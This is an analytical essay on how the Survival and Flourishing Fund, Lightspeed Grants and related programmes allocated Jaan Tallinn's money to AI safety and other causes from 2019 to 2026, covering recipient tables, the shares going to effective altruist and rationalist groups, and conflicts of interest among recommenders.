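Applicants also did better if they had a story that recommenders recognised. Recommenders tended to accept plans to write AI policy papers, gain influence or pass money on to other projects as the sort of thing that does some good. They were less receptive to ambitious projects that would probably fail, because they looked for a record of concrete successes. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, arguing that the most valuable projects are often long shots.

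Knowing insiders helped applicants, because insiders hear about the fund and know what a good application looks like. A recommender who already knows an applicant, or trusts someone who does, can also skip hours of checking. Mowshowitz adds that recommenders gave the benefit of the doubt to applicants with a credible effective altruist label, because they expected such people to avoid embarrassing or risky behaviour. Access also mattered in his own experience. Once he realised that he could invite applicants, he invited Emergent Ventures India, which received $115,000.

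He praises the other recommenders for cooperating honestly and doesn't accuse anyone of favouritism. He blames a shortage of time and a surplus of money. He writes that any one of the six, if given control of the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. Applicants therefore had to get past a series of objections rather than really compete with each other, and those who succeeded could expect about as much money as they could use.

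If he is right about the surplus, many of these grants made less difference than their size suggests. Mowshowitz guessed that some effective altruist organisations he would have been excited to fund had not applied because they didn't need the money. SFF's money probably mattered most to applicants who could not easily raise it elsewhere, but a process that favours insiders was also most likely to miss them.

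### Where the money went

Seven organisations received over a third of everything SFF distributed in these four years:

| Recipient | Total, 2019–2022 | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, including LessWrong | $3.63 million | Rationalist |
| Alpenglow Group, later the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $2.81 million | British think tank, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism |
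| Center for Applied Rationality | $2.22 million | Rationalist |
| Alignment Research Center | $2.18 million | AI alignment research |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $2.09 million | Effective altruist fund |
| Topos Institute | $1.95 million | Mathematical research |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | $1.72 million | Research on food supply after a global catastrophe |

SFF lists its grants to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, under several names. Together they total $2.34 million, including $898,000 for Critch's own work there, and would rank the center third. Some of the small grants had little to do with either community. In early 2022 the recommenders gave $5,000 each to a cave exploration society and AddisCoder, a programming school, both of which had already received larger speculation grants.

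Mowshowitz claims that most of the money in his round went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding. The amounts in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) roughly support this. Five recipients took their grants through the Centre for Effective Altruism or the Effective Altruism Foundation, and together received $4.81 million, almost exactly half of the round. They were the LTFF, the EA Infrastructure Fund, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Alpenglow and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some of them may have used the two organisations only as fiscal sponsors. The two recipients that were themselves effective altruist funds received 22% of the round.

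His round was unusual. The round six months earlier had nearly the same amount of money, but only 17% of it went through effective altruist charities and 23% went to the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong, based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). In the other rounds of 2020 and 2022, the effective altruist share ranged from about 2% to 15%. Over all four years it was 19%, compared with 15% for Lightcone, the Center for Applied Rationality and MIRI combined. "Captured" is a fair word for the second half of 2021 but not for the whole period.

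SFF and the effective altruist funders backed some of the same groups. Redwood Research got $1,274,000 from SFF in 2022 and has received much more from Coefficient Giving. David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge got $1 million from SFF in the first half of 2021, and EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists an LTFF grant of up to $200,000 for the same lab.

SFF's grants to the LTFF mixed the two channels more thoroughly, because effective altruist grantmakers made the final choice of projects. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) report in *July 2021* that the LTFF had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, more than two thirds of the $982,469 it gave out in the period they cover. SFF's recommenders decided how much of Tallinn's money the LTFF should get, and the LTFF's managers, including Habryka, then chose which projects to spend it on.

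## Lightspeed Grants, 2023

In June 2023 Habryka opened his own grant programme, Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran. He had been choosing grants for the LTFF and SFF for more than five years, and thought that both the grants and the treatment of applicants could be better. Lightspeed kept SFF's main donor and the S-process but used different evaluators. SFF held a round at the same time, so we can compare how the two panels allocated the same donor's money.

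### What Habryka wanted to fix

Habryka (2023) complained in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* that application forms were needlessly complicated and that grantmakers could take months to answer, often without any update. Donors added to the delay by playing "donor-chicken", where each waits for others to fund a project first. These delays hurt small experiments badly, because someone with a promising trial project could wait months for the money to start it and months more for the money to continue.

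He also complained about donors' options. They could fund their own acquaintances, set up a foundation, or give to a fund like the LTFF and learn little about where their money went, especially now that the LTFF was explaining fewer of its grants in public. Lightspeed would let donors read the applications, choose among the evaluators or bring their own, and fund projects directly.

The LTFF's figures make the complaint about speed look a little harsh. In the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, including Habryka, put the median response time at 29 days. Half of the applicants waited longer than that, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took. But the standard turnaround Lightspeed offered was longer than the LTFF's median.

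Lightspeed Grants offered applicants an answer within 60 days, around the start of August, or within 14 days if they needed one urgently. The budget was $5 million, and people could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million. The form was meant to take one to two hours, and Habryka held weekly video sessions where procrastinators could fill it in together. He aimed to eventually answer most applicants within two weeks. One of his colleagues proposed calling the program "Quite Fast Grants" and reserving the Lightspeed name for grants made in about 24 hours.

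The form does seem to have been short. Chen applied on behalf of Manifund, a platform that gives individuals budgets for making grants. He linked to an existing post as part of his project summary and asked for budgets for "5-20 offbeat individuals", some of whom might have no connection to effective altruism. He wrote that he shared Lightspeed's belief that effective altruist funding was too centralised. He gave Linchuan Zhang, who co-wrote the LTFF's report, as a reference. Manifund does not appear among the recipients.

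Habryka also listed seven past grants by the SFF and the LTFF, an effective altruist fund, as examples of what he hoped to fund. They included $23,544 for a podcast on AI risk, $200,000 for the prediction market Manifold and $13,000 for a group developing a vaccine that people could give themselves. At least four of the seven grantees seem to have received Lightspeed recommendations too.

### How it differed from SFF

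Ian David Moss, commenting on *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, said he was "super confused" about how Lightspeed related to SFF. Tallinn was the main funder of both, and both had a handful of evaluators using an app Lightcone had developed. Lightspeed's urgent grants came out of SFF speculators' budgets. The only important difference he could find was turnaround time, and he asked whether organisations should apply to both.

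Habryka answered that Lightspeed was "a kind of spinoff of the SFF", and a way to make different methods of distributing money compete for funding from Tallinn and others. He had already changed the app and the evaluation process, and expected larger differences in later rounds. For the moment, the main difference for applicants was the evaluators. None of Lightspeed's had served in the last SFF round or would serve in the next one, so he thought applying to both made "a pretty large difference".

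Lightspeed gave applicants a second group of people to persuade, but hardly a second source of money. The second group was useful because one enthusiast can be enough to get a project funded under the S-process. It helped much less if Tallinn didn't want to fund the work, since he made the final decisions in both programmes.

Five evaluators each received $20,000. Lightcone and the funders chose them for their good general reasoning and for networks that included applicants and their references. Choosing evaluators for their networks risked the bias towards insiders that Mowshowitz had described at SFF. The launch announcement did not name the evaluators, so we can't count how many had worked for effective altruist funders.

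Urgent grants, which had a 14-day track, were even less independent of SFF. In this round, SFF's people decided on the applications and SFF's money paid for the grants, though Habryka planned to recruit Lightspeed's own grantors later.

It is less certain who acted as fiscal sponsor, though the evidence favours Hack Club Bank. Habryka named it in the launch announcement and told a commenter that it charged a fee and would probably work with other donors too. However, *Exploratory Grants in AI Safety*, a Granted AI listing that reproduces text from Lightspeed's website, names EA Funds, the organisation behind the LTFF. The copied text begins with a warning that it is a draft and should not be shared, so it may describe a plan that Lightcone dropped. But it also says that applications are closed, which suggests that someone was still updating the page after the deadline.

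### Six hundred applications

Lightspeed received about 600 applications. They asked for about $150 million by default and $350 million at most, according to a rejection email that one applicant described in the comments on Wentworth (2023), *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. The applicant calculated that Lightspeed's $5 million budget would cover only about 3% of the default requests. Lightspeed eventually recommended nearly twice that budget, or about 6% of the default requests. Its list has 95 entries, roughly one for every six applications. The LTFF accepted 37% of its applications in the period its report covers.

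Many of the rejected projects may have been good ones. In earlier years, grantmakers had mostly told Wentworth that they had more money than promising alignment projects. He now heard the opposite, and gave Lightspeed as one example. Habryka thought that $15 million to $20 million of the requests met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and that with more time he might have found another $5 million to $10 million. A commenter on Wentworth's post built a model that estimated only $2 million to $3 million of high-quality requests, but its range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, so it hardly contradicts Habryka. Habryka's estimate is the better guide because he had read the applications, though he also had to raise money for the programme.

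If he was right, many good projects had no obvious source of funding. The collapse of FTX had removed a large source of grants, and the LTFF was short of money too. A second group of evaluators is most useful when the first has turned down good projects for lack of time or interest. But in 2023 the main shortage was money, which new evaluators could not supply unless they brought new donors.

### Were the answers on time?

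At the launch, a commenter complained that effective altruist organisations often promised to reply by a certain date and then didn't, and asked why Lightspeed would be different. Habryka called this fair. He was confident about the August date. He thought applicants on the urgent track would hear within 14 days, but warned that the answer might often be a rejection.

The standard deadline slipped only a little. On July 29 Lightspeed told applicants to expect a final decision around August 14 and money by the end of the month. One applicant had still heard nothing months later, and Habryka found in the records that an email sent on August 8 had bounced. An applicant who heard on August 8 would have waited between 33 and 62 days, depending on whether they applied on the last day, the first, or in between.

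The urgent track is harder to judge, but the 14-day promise appears to have failed for many people. Over 200 people who had asked for an urgent grant while staying in the main round received the July 29 email, which said that "the time for venture granting is now over". By then even the latest applicants had been waiting 23 days, and there would have been little reason to send the email if they had already been clearly refused. Habryka later recalled, in *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, that everyone had learned within two weeks whether they would get an urgent grant, but he was writing from memory, and the email is better evidence.

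In the same discussion, a commenter wrote that decisions had taken much longer than expected but were still fairly quick, and that Lightspeed had communicated far better than the LTFF. The commenter also thought the S-process was a strange choice for a programme meant to be fast, since one missing input can delay the whole calculation. Habryka replied that the urgent grants are part of the process, and that he knew of no faster way to get a decision. His reply is a reasonable defence of SFF's speculation grants, but it implies that the full round is slower.

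### Two tranches and a second round next door

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published Lightspeed's results with its own, at Tallinn's request. Lightspeed had recommended $9.62 million in grants, and SFF had recommended $9.16 million in its round. Another $2.51 million beyond the evaluators' recommendations had already gone out in speculation grants and one personal grant from Tallinn, bringing the total to $21.29 million.

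Lightspeed made its grants in two tranches. By my addition of the published amounts, the first was $5.67 million, close to the original budget, and the second was $3.95 million. Habryka recalled that extra money arrived late and led Lightcone to reverse some rejections, and the second tranche probably reflects that money. Of the second tranche, $1.92 million went to 27 recipients who had received nothing in the first, and $2.04 million went to 51 who had.

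Because Lightspeed's amounts went into SFF's calculation, SFF's round only had to supply whatever was missing from the total its recommenders wanted an applicant to have. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund seems to be an example. Lightspeed recommended $22,125 for it and SFF's round $397,875, and the two odd-looking amounts add up to exactly $420,000. (The fund had already received a $600,000 speculation grant, so neither recommendation gave it any more money.)

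Speculation grants offset part of Lightspeed's second tranche in the same way for four recipients: the Action Fund, the alignment research group Orthogonal, the researcher training programme SERI MATS, and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Orthogonal kept its $438,000 from the first tranche and a speculation grant of $275,000, but did not receive the $55,000 that Lightspeed added in the second. Across the four, about $451,000 of Lightspeed's recommendations did not change what the recipients received.

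Using different evaluators and letting more kinds of people apply gave Lightspeed a very different list of recipients from SFF's. Only 11 of Lightspeed's 95 recipients also had a positive recommendation from SFF's panel. Those 11 accounted for 23% of the money that Lightspeed recommended and 56% of the money in SFF's round. The Lightspeed share is low partly because Lightspeed was open to individuals. SFF's recommenders also had reason to skip anyone Lightspeed had already fully funded.

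It is much less clear whether Lightspeed also increased total funding. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023), by Vilhelm Skoglund and a co-author, counted Lightspeed among five new grantmakers that year but could not establish how much of their money was additional, since Tallinn was already funding such work. SFF had forecast that its own round would distribute between $9 million and $21 million, and the total was at the very bottom of that range. Tallinn may have moved money from SFF to Lightspeed. For the 11 recipients that both programmes funded, a Lightspeed grant could have reduced what SFF paid.

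SFF's round had a second funder, the Future of Life Institute, which supplied $1.55 million, or 17% of the recommended amount. Tallinn supplied the rest. The published table lists every Lightspeed grant under Tallinn's name. Habryka had invited other donors to join, and SFF called Tallinn the "largest" funder of both rounds, so the table may leave out smaller contributions. Any such contributions can't have been large if Habryka's later figure of about $10 million for the whole round is right.

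### Researchers, campaigners and the Centre for Effective Altruism

Lightspeed's median grant was about $55,000, compared with about $188,000 in SFF's round. Of Lightspeed's 95 entries, 52 are listed under a person's name, though a few of these were probably for organisations. The 52 came to $3.9 million, or 41% of the total. The largest of them included $404,200 for litigation on AI safety (Schnabel), $269,200 for a theory of cognition (Hebbar) and $266,000 for alignment research (Payor).

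Some of the smaller grants were unusual for an AI safety programme. One applicant, Van Nostrand, received $60,000 for work on vegan nutrition, $22,500 for a project on stimulants and $19,300 for one on paradigms. A $59,200 grant went towards an assistant for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Sixty-eight entries have no stated purpose beyond their titles, only a note that a Lightspeed announcement would provide it.

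Three grants went to campaigns to stop or pause AI development: $88,900 for Elmore's AI Moratorium Movement, $30,000 for Colbourn's AGI Moratorium and $20,000 for PauseAI. Together they received $138,900, or 1.4% of Lightspeed's total. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and online services for the effective altruism movement, received almost three times as much.

The effective altruist share depends on which organisations one counts. The table below includes every recipient whose grant went through Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, or through Effective Altruism Sweden.

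| Recipient | Lightspeed recommendation |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $197,659 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, Events team | $166,000 |
| Effective Altruism Sweden, rationality research project | $126,600 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, Online team | $126,000 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, Community Health team | $113,000 |
| Wytham Abbey | $76,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$817,259** |

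This comes to 8.5% of Lightspeed's money. The three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism and the LTFF account for 6.3%. The figure rises to 10.8% if we add the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted towards SFF's effective altruist share in 2021 but now took its grants through another charity, Founders Pledge. All three are well below SFF's 19% between 2019 and 2022. They would be higher if we counted individual researchers who consider themselves effective altruists, or if some of the 68 sparsely described grants went through effective altruist charities.

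By the same rule as the table, SFF gave 10.3% of its own round to effective altruist organisations, or 19.4% if one counts the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Lightspeed gave a smaller share, though the gap depends heavily on how one classes that think tank.

By the rule in the table, effective altruist organisations received 2.3% of the first tranche and 17.4% of the second. The Centre for Effective Altruism received nothing from the first. Most likely, Lightspeed's evaluators ranked the Centre's teams below most of the researchers and small projects, so they were funded only when more money arrived. Tallinn may also have changed how much he trusted each evaluator between the tranches, in which case the new money followed different priorities.

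Rationalist organisations did no better, as none of Lightspeed's money went to MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality or Lightcone under their own names. SFF's concurrent round did recommend $410,000 for Lightcone. A programme run by rationalists therefore gave more to effective altruist institutions than to the main rationalist ones. Lightcone's own absence is unsurprising because it had an obvious conflict of interest.

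The grant to the LTFF also tied Lightspeed to effective altruist money. Open Philanthropy was then replacing its direct support for the LTFF with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. If Tallinn's contribution qualified, it would also have brought in money from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the LTFF's managers would have chosen how to spend both. In September 2023 the fund estimated that it was $450,000 a month short. Lightspeed and SFF together recommended $762,000 for it, which would cover less than two months of the shortfall.

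Overlap with Open Philanthropy's other grantees is harder to measure. A commenter from FAR AI, a research organisation for which Lightspeed recommended $472,577, wrote under Wentworth's post that most people in the field got the majority of their money directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy. The commenter thought that Open Philanthropy handled this responsibly but that the field needed other funders. Tallinn's money, through Lightspeed, gave FAR AI some protection if Open Philanthropy withdrew. An individual with a $30,000 grant and no other funder may not have been able to do the work without it.

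### Tallinn's million for MIT

Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before SFF's recommenders had finished. They later recommended giving the group $223,000. Tallinn's grant replaced that recommendation, so the group received $777,000 more than it would have if he had waited and followed their advice.

Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the other funder of SFF's round, with Tallinn. Tallinn already knew about this group and may have known things about it that the recommenders didn't. The money was his own, so he broke no rule by spending it this way. Still, he alone decided on the $1 million, which was more than the evaluators recommended for any applicant in either round.

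Tallinn made this large grant outside the process, which is useful evidence about who chooses. But the extra $777,000 was less than 4% of everything distributed in the two rounds, so one such decision does not make the evaluators' work a formality. The evaluators had not yet made their recommendation when he made the grant, so he was not rejecting it.

### Why there was no second round

Habryka said at the launch that there would probably be more money in future rounds. When a commenter later asked whether Lightspeed would run again soon, he answered "Probably not". A prediction market at the time gave a 30% chance of another round before the end of 2024, but none took place.

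In *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, he gave three reasons for not running another round. The first had taken about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it his own, on top of the $100,000 for evaluators. FTX was suing Lightcone, which made it awkward to hand out millions of dollars. And Lightcone could not find anyone to pay for running the programme. Open Philanthropy had told him that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped funding that too. He thought he would need about $500,000 a year to start again.

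The refusal bears on how separate Lightspeed was from effective altruist funding. Open Philanthropy put no money into Lightspeed's grants and had no vote on them, but Lightcone had depended on its funding for other work and had hoped it would help pay for Lightspeed. A grant program can have its own donor and evaluators and still close because an effective altruist funder won't cover its overheads. Tallinn could have paid the $500,000 in overheads himself, since it was about 5% of what Lightspeed distributed.

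Lightcone now charges donors directly, through a standard 5% fee on top of each grant made on *Lightcone Commons*, which took up Lightspeed's approach in 2026. The fee pays for the evaluators and the platform. The LTFF, one of the models Habryka had set out to improve on, is shutting down. *Closing the LTFF* reports that, where applicants gave permission, almost all of its applications have moved to the new platform.

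## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds of 2024 to 2026

Lightspeed never held a second round, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) kept growing. By its own figures, SFF paid out $21 million in its round for the first half of 2023, about twice the estimate. The main round of 2024 came to $19.86 million and the 2025 round to $34.92 million. Over the same period, SFF went from its usual six recommenders to twelve and divided them into three tracks.

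The fund also tried some smaller experiments. In a separate round in 2024, it put $4.1 million into "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", features built into AI chips that would let outsiders verify or limit what the chips do. A new Initiative Committee began making grants that nobody had applied for.

### Three tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced its tracks in 2024 and kept them for 2026. Through the Fairness Track, SFF looks for ways to use AI to "empower the disempowered". The track's topics include monopolies in AI, discrimination, and how much say people outside rich countries have over the technology. Through the Freedom Track, SFF looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating power in governments or companies. This track covers free speech, privacy, property, and the right of self-governing territories to regulate technology differently from one another. The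 Main Track has the largest budget because SFF hopes its grants will serve both sets of values and many others.

SFF has told its speculators that the tracks might fund proposals that earlier rounds would not have funded. The Fairness Track did so in its first year. Nine of the 80 entries on SFF's 2024 list had no speculation grant, and eight of those nine got most or all of their money from the Fairness Track. They included Emma Pierson's research at the University of California, Berkeley ($365,000), Brown University's AI Governance Lab ($326,000) and an organisation called JUSTICE ($258,000). The eight received 83% of the money the track recommended, so its recommenders mostly supported applicants whom SFF's speculators had not chosen.

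The effect was much weaker in 2025. Only three recipients depended entirely on the Fairness Track that year, and all three already had speculation grants. The track's share of the recommended money fell from 12% to 5%.

The Freedom Track's share rose from 17% to 41%, and the track was no longer very specialised. Applicants can flag a proposal for either track or both, but every recommender may consider every eligible application. In 2025, applications flagged for freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all the recommenders combined. The Freedom Track's three members recommended $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that went to applications not flagged for freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that so many recommenders crossed the boundaries between tracks that the tracks became less meaningful.

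By then the Freedom Track was effectively a second general panel, with half as many members as the Main Track and nearly as much money. Its members directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. In Mowshowitz's 2021 round, the recommender with the most money had only about twice as much as the one with the least.

### Who the recommenders were

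SFF publishes the names and tracks of recommenders who consent, but not their affiliations. The table lists the work each is publicly known for, and the last column classifies them by where they made their careers.

| Recommender | Year and track | Known as | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 2024, Main | Author of the blog Astral Codex Ten | Rationalist |
| Benjamin Todd | 2024, Main | Co-founder of 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist |
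| Deger Turan | 2024, Main | Chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus | Other |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2024 and 2025, Freedom | Blogger on AI | Rationalist |
| Nell Watson | 2024 and 2025, Freedom | AI ethicist, founder of EthicsNet | Other |
| Irene Solaiman | 2024 and 2025, Fairness | Policy head at the AI company Hugging Face | Other |
| Malo Bourgon | 2025, Main | Chief executive of MIRI | Rationalist |
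| Nate Soares | 2025, Main | President of MIRI | Rationalist |
| Nathan Labenz | 2025, Main | Host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution | Other |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2025, Main | AI governance researcher at Cambridge | Other |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | 2025, Fairness | Philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University | Other |
| Bálint Gyevnár | 2025, Fairness | AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University | Other |

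In 2024 the named recommenders were two rationalists, one effective altruist and three others, and six more stayed anonymous. In 2025 the named recommenders were three rationalists, no effective altruists and six others, and three more stayed anonymous.

Some of these labels are debatable. Alexander has defended effective altruism for years and could count as a member of both communities. Ó hÉigeartaigh was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, and he has worked alongside effective altruists for most of his career.

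Half of the 2024 panel was anonymous, so either community could have had a majority. Neither had one in 2025. Even if all three anonymous recommenders were effective altruists, and Ó hÉigeartaigh counted as a fourth, effective altruists would have held only a third of the places. Rationalists could have held at most half. Mowshowitz said that most members of the 2021 panel reasoned like effective altruists, but it would be hard to say the same of the 2025 panel. The Fairness Track's members came almost entirely from universities and industry, though they had the least money to direct.

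### Where the money went

About $29 million (86%) of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 went to AI work, and about $2.6 million (7%) went to biosecurity. These shares are estimates because some recipients work in more than one area. The AI total would be $28.2 million if none of those recipients were counted as AI organisations, and $30.6 million if all of them were. Nearly all the biosecurity money went to SecureDNA and SecureBio. The remaining 7% went to other subjects, including fertility, longevity, forecasting and mathematics.

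A rougher sorting of the 2024 list puts AI at about four fifths. Earlier, SFF had given more to other catastrophic risks. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, one of its largest recipients between 2019 and 2022, was recommended $30,000 in 2025, less than the $40,000 speculation grant it already had.

Eight recipients were each recommended more than $1 million in 2025, and together they account for a third of the total:

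| Recipient | Recommended | Matching pledge within that | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 | Forecasts of AI progress |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | – | Polling and policy advocacy |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | Warnings about superintelligent AI, and policy |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | – | Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 | LessWrong and related projects |
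| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $22,000 | Policy research |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | Alignment research and fellowships |

The ranking had changed a great deal since 2024. The Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm, the Action Fund, topped that year's list with a combined $2.77 million, but received $1.06 million in 2025. The AI Policy Institute's funding rose from $142,000 to $1.6 million, and MIRI's rose about thirtyfold from $54,000. SFF warns applicants that a past grant doesn't guarantee another, partly because the recommenders change.

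Much of the 2025 money depended on other donors. SFF lists 29 matching pledges worth $8.83 million. Recipients could choose their own matching rate, and most pledges pay one dollar for each dollar the recipient raises elsewhere. Lightcone, FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Effective Institutions Project all chose the lowest rate, so together they must raise $9.1 million to collect $2.3 million. Other donors would have to give about $15.4 million for all 29 pledges to pay out in full.

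SFF hopes the pledges will bring in new donors and make grantees less dependent on any one of them. Their effect on SFF's separateness from effective altruist funders is less clear, because the published terms require only "outside" money. If a grant from Coefficient Giving counts, the pledges shift Tallinn's money towards organisations that can get money from an effective altruist funder.

In 2024, SFF still supported two grantmakers with roots in effective altruism. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund received $530,000 and Longview Philanthropy $522,000, both from the Main Track. The 2025 list includes no such grantmaker, and the only organisation on it with effective altruism in its name is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which received $117,000. A wider count includes think tanks, such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that used to receive SFF's money through effective altruist charities.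 By that count, the effective altruist share fell from 19% between 2019 and 2022 to 11% in 2024 and 5% in 2025.

Lightcone and MIRI together received 3% of the money in 2024 and 8.5% in 2025, when they overtook the effective altruist institutions, although most of the money went to organisations that don't clearly belong to either group. Lightcone also received about $1.2 million in 2025 as fiscal sponsor for four other projects, including AI Lab Watch and John Wentworth's research.

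The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports two simulations of what SFF's recommenders would have done with a larger budget, one with an extra $5 million and one with an extra $15 million. In the first, SecureBio would have received another $780,000, and Manifold for Charity, the charity behind Manifund, would have received $580,000 after getting nothing in the actual round. In the second, the largest increase, $1.21 million, would have gone to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This is fairly good evidence that the recommenders wanted to fund more projects than the round had money for. It is weaker evidence about which projects those were, because for the last $10 million SFF had to extrapolate from how much Tallinn had trusted each recommender so far.

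### Two MIRI leaders and a grant to MIRI

Bourgon and Soares run MIRI, the third-largest recipient in the round where they served. If SFF still applied its 2021 conflict rules, neither could have joined the discussion of MIRI or directed money to it.

The amounts fit that reading. Both men sat on the Main Track, which supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, and any of that track's other four members could have recommended that sum. The remaining $1,561,000, or 97%, came from the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz and Watson served with one anonymous recommender. At least one of those three must have wanted MIRI to receive a large grant.

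A second, weaker clue is that MIRI got nothing from the synthetic mean recommender, which averages everyone's curves, while Palisade got $216,000 from it despite receiving less money overall. If two of the twelve recommenders had entered very high values for MIRI, its average would probably have been higher.

There is no public statement of what Bourgon and Soares did. SFF's announcement names them and breaks down MIRI's grant by track, but doesn't mention conflicts of interest or recusals. The amounts can't show whether working with two MIRI leaders for months made the other recommenders favor MIRI more. A rule that keeps people out of one discussion doesn't remove that kind of influence, and neither would a published list of recusals. The list would, however, let outsiders check that SFF had followed its rules.

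MIRI had already been awarded $215,000 of the total as a speculation grant. The remaining $1,392,000 was a one-to-one matching pledge, so MIRI had to raise the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025 to collect all of it. This was a partial check on the recommenders, who could not secure the full sum for MIRI unless outside donors also decided that it deserved support.

Other grants in these rounds raise harder questions because the money came from a track on which someone from the funded organisation was a recommender. In 2024 the Freedom Track recommended $33,000 for Balsa Policy Institute, which Mowshowitz founded. In 2025 it recommended $79,000 for Creed.Space, a project of Watson's EthicsNet. Both recommenders may well have recused themselves, but that would have left only two people on the track to judge a colleague's project, one or both of whom chose to fund it. The figures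 don't show whether this happened or whether the recommenders funded their own organisations.

MIRI was also one of two fiscal sponsors for the Eisenstat Research Program, which received $593,000, including $251,000 from the Main Track. The conflict is much milder than with a grant to MIRI itself, but a rule about employers could easily miss such a case.

### The 2026 round

SFF expects to distribute $14 million to $28 million through the three tracks in 2026. It has added three theme rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare, and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". Tallinn funds all of them. Each theme has its own recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and only they review its applications.

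The themes are meant to bring in organisations that SFF has rarely funded, though SFF still connects each theme to AI. It argues that the way people treat animals now may shape how AI systems treat sentient beings later, and that people who can enhance their own intelligence might keep pace with AI instead of being replaced by it. Applicants don't have to show a connection to AI, and the three themes account for 30% of the expected total, so AI's share of the money could fall well below 86%.

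The main round closed to applicants in April. SFF planned to announce that round's recommendations in September and the theme rounds' recommendations by the end of November. That summer the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) still listed all the results as due between September and November. SFF does not appear to have published a list of recipients by early December, so its 2026 totals remain estimates. SFF has exceeded the top of its estimate in every round since 2023.

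### A process under strain

Mowshowitz (2026), who was serving as a recommender for the fourth time, gives the fullest inside account of the round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. He writes that the recommenders faced more than 200 applications, even after SFF had filtered out those without an initial endorsement. Nobody could keep track of that many, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

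SFF asks each recommender to work about 30 hours. Spending five minutes on each of 200 applications would take nearly 17 of those hours. Mowshowitz has consistently worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time, although he already knew the process and many of the applicants. He blames some of this on procedures that made recommenders return to every application several times without learning much. If all twelve recommenders on the three tracks worked only 30 hours each, they would allocate between $39,000 and $78,000 per hour.

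He has no solution to a deeper problem. Recommenders have to express everything they think about a grant in one curve, the marginal value function, and they were trying to use it to settle many different questions at once. More complicated inputs might separate those questions but would take even more time.

In 2021 he thought SFF had too much money, but in 2026 he found the opportunities much better and would have been happy to see his choices funded with "vastly more money" than the round had. That agrees with SFF's simulations for 2025. If he is right, an extra dollar from Tallinn probably does more good now than it did in 2021, but a poor decision also does more harm, because it takes money from a project that could have used it.

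Mowshowitz also mentions a post by "Zack" and calls its specific criticisms of the process valid. He gives neither a title nor a surname, but the post is probably *SFF is very suboptimal*, the critique by another recommender in the 2026 round. Mowshowitz's support matters because his overall opinion of SFF is still positive, and he credits the 2026 round with better software and useful AI tools. However, he was writing to promote Lightcone Commons, where he had agreed to be an evaluator and evaluators earn a fee, so he had some reason to emphasise the contrast between the two.

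SFF disputes some descriptions of its rules. When Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, he listed ways in which it would be less demanding than SFF, and SFF's staff corrected him on three of them:

- Habryka had written that an application needs a speculation grant before SFF will consider it. Staff replied that recommenders can "whitelist" any application that arrived on time, as long as they evaluate it themselves.
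- He had also said that SFF made recommenders use a set rubric. Staff knew of no such requirement. A recommender has to draw a curve, write some kind of note and give applicants a little feedback. They guessed that the idea came from an AI tool that compares notes with a checklist of seven useful features and suggests improvements, which recommenders are free to ignore.
- On his claim that evaluators had to look comprehensively at every application, staff answered that they only have to skim them all.

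Habryka withdrew the claim about the rubric, which he had heard from a recent recommender. He softened his wording on speculation grants, but said he still wouldn't feel comfortable telling applicants that the grants were optional in any meaningful way. SFF describes whitelisting as rare, which supports him. An applicant with no contacts among the recommenders would be unwise to count on being whitelisted.

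The correction about skimming is fair, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's complaint about how much time recommenders lose by having to look at everything, even briefly. On Lightcone Commons, he planned to leave out any application outside the areas he knows.

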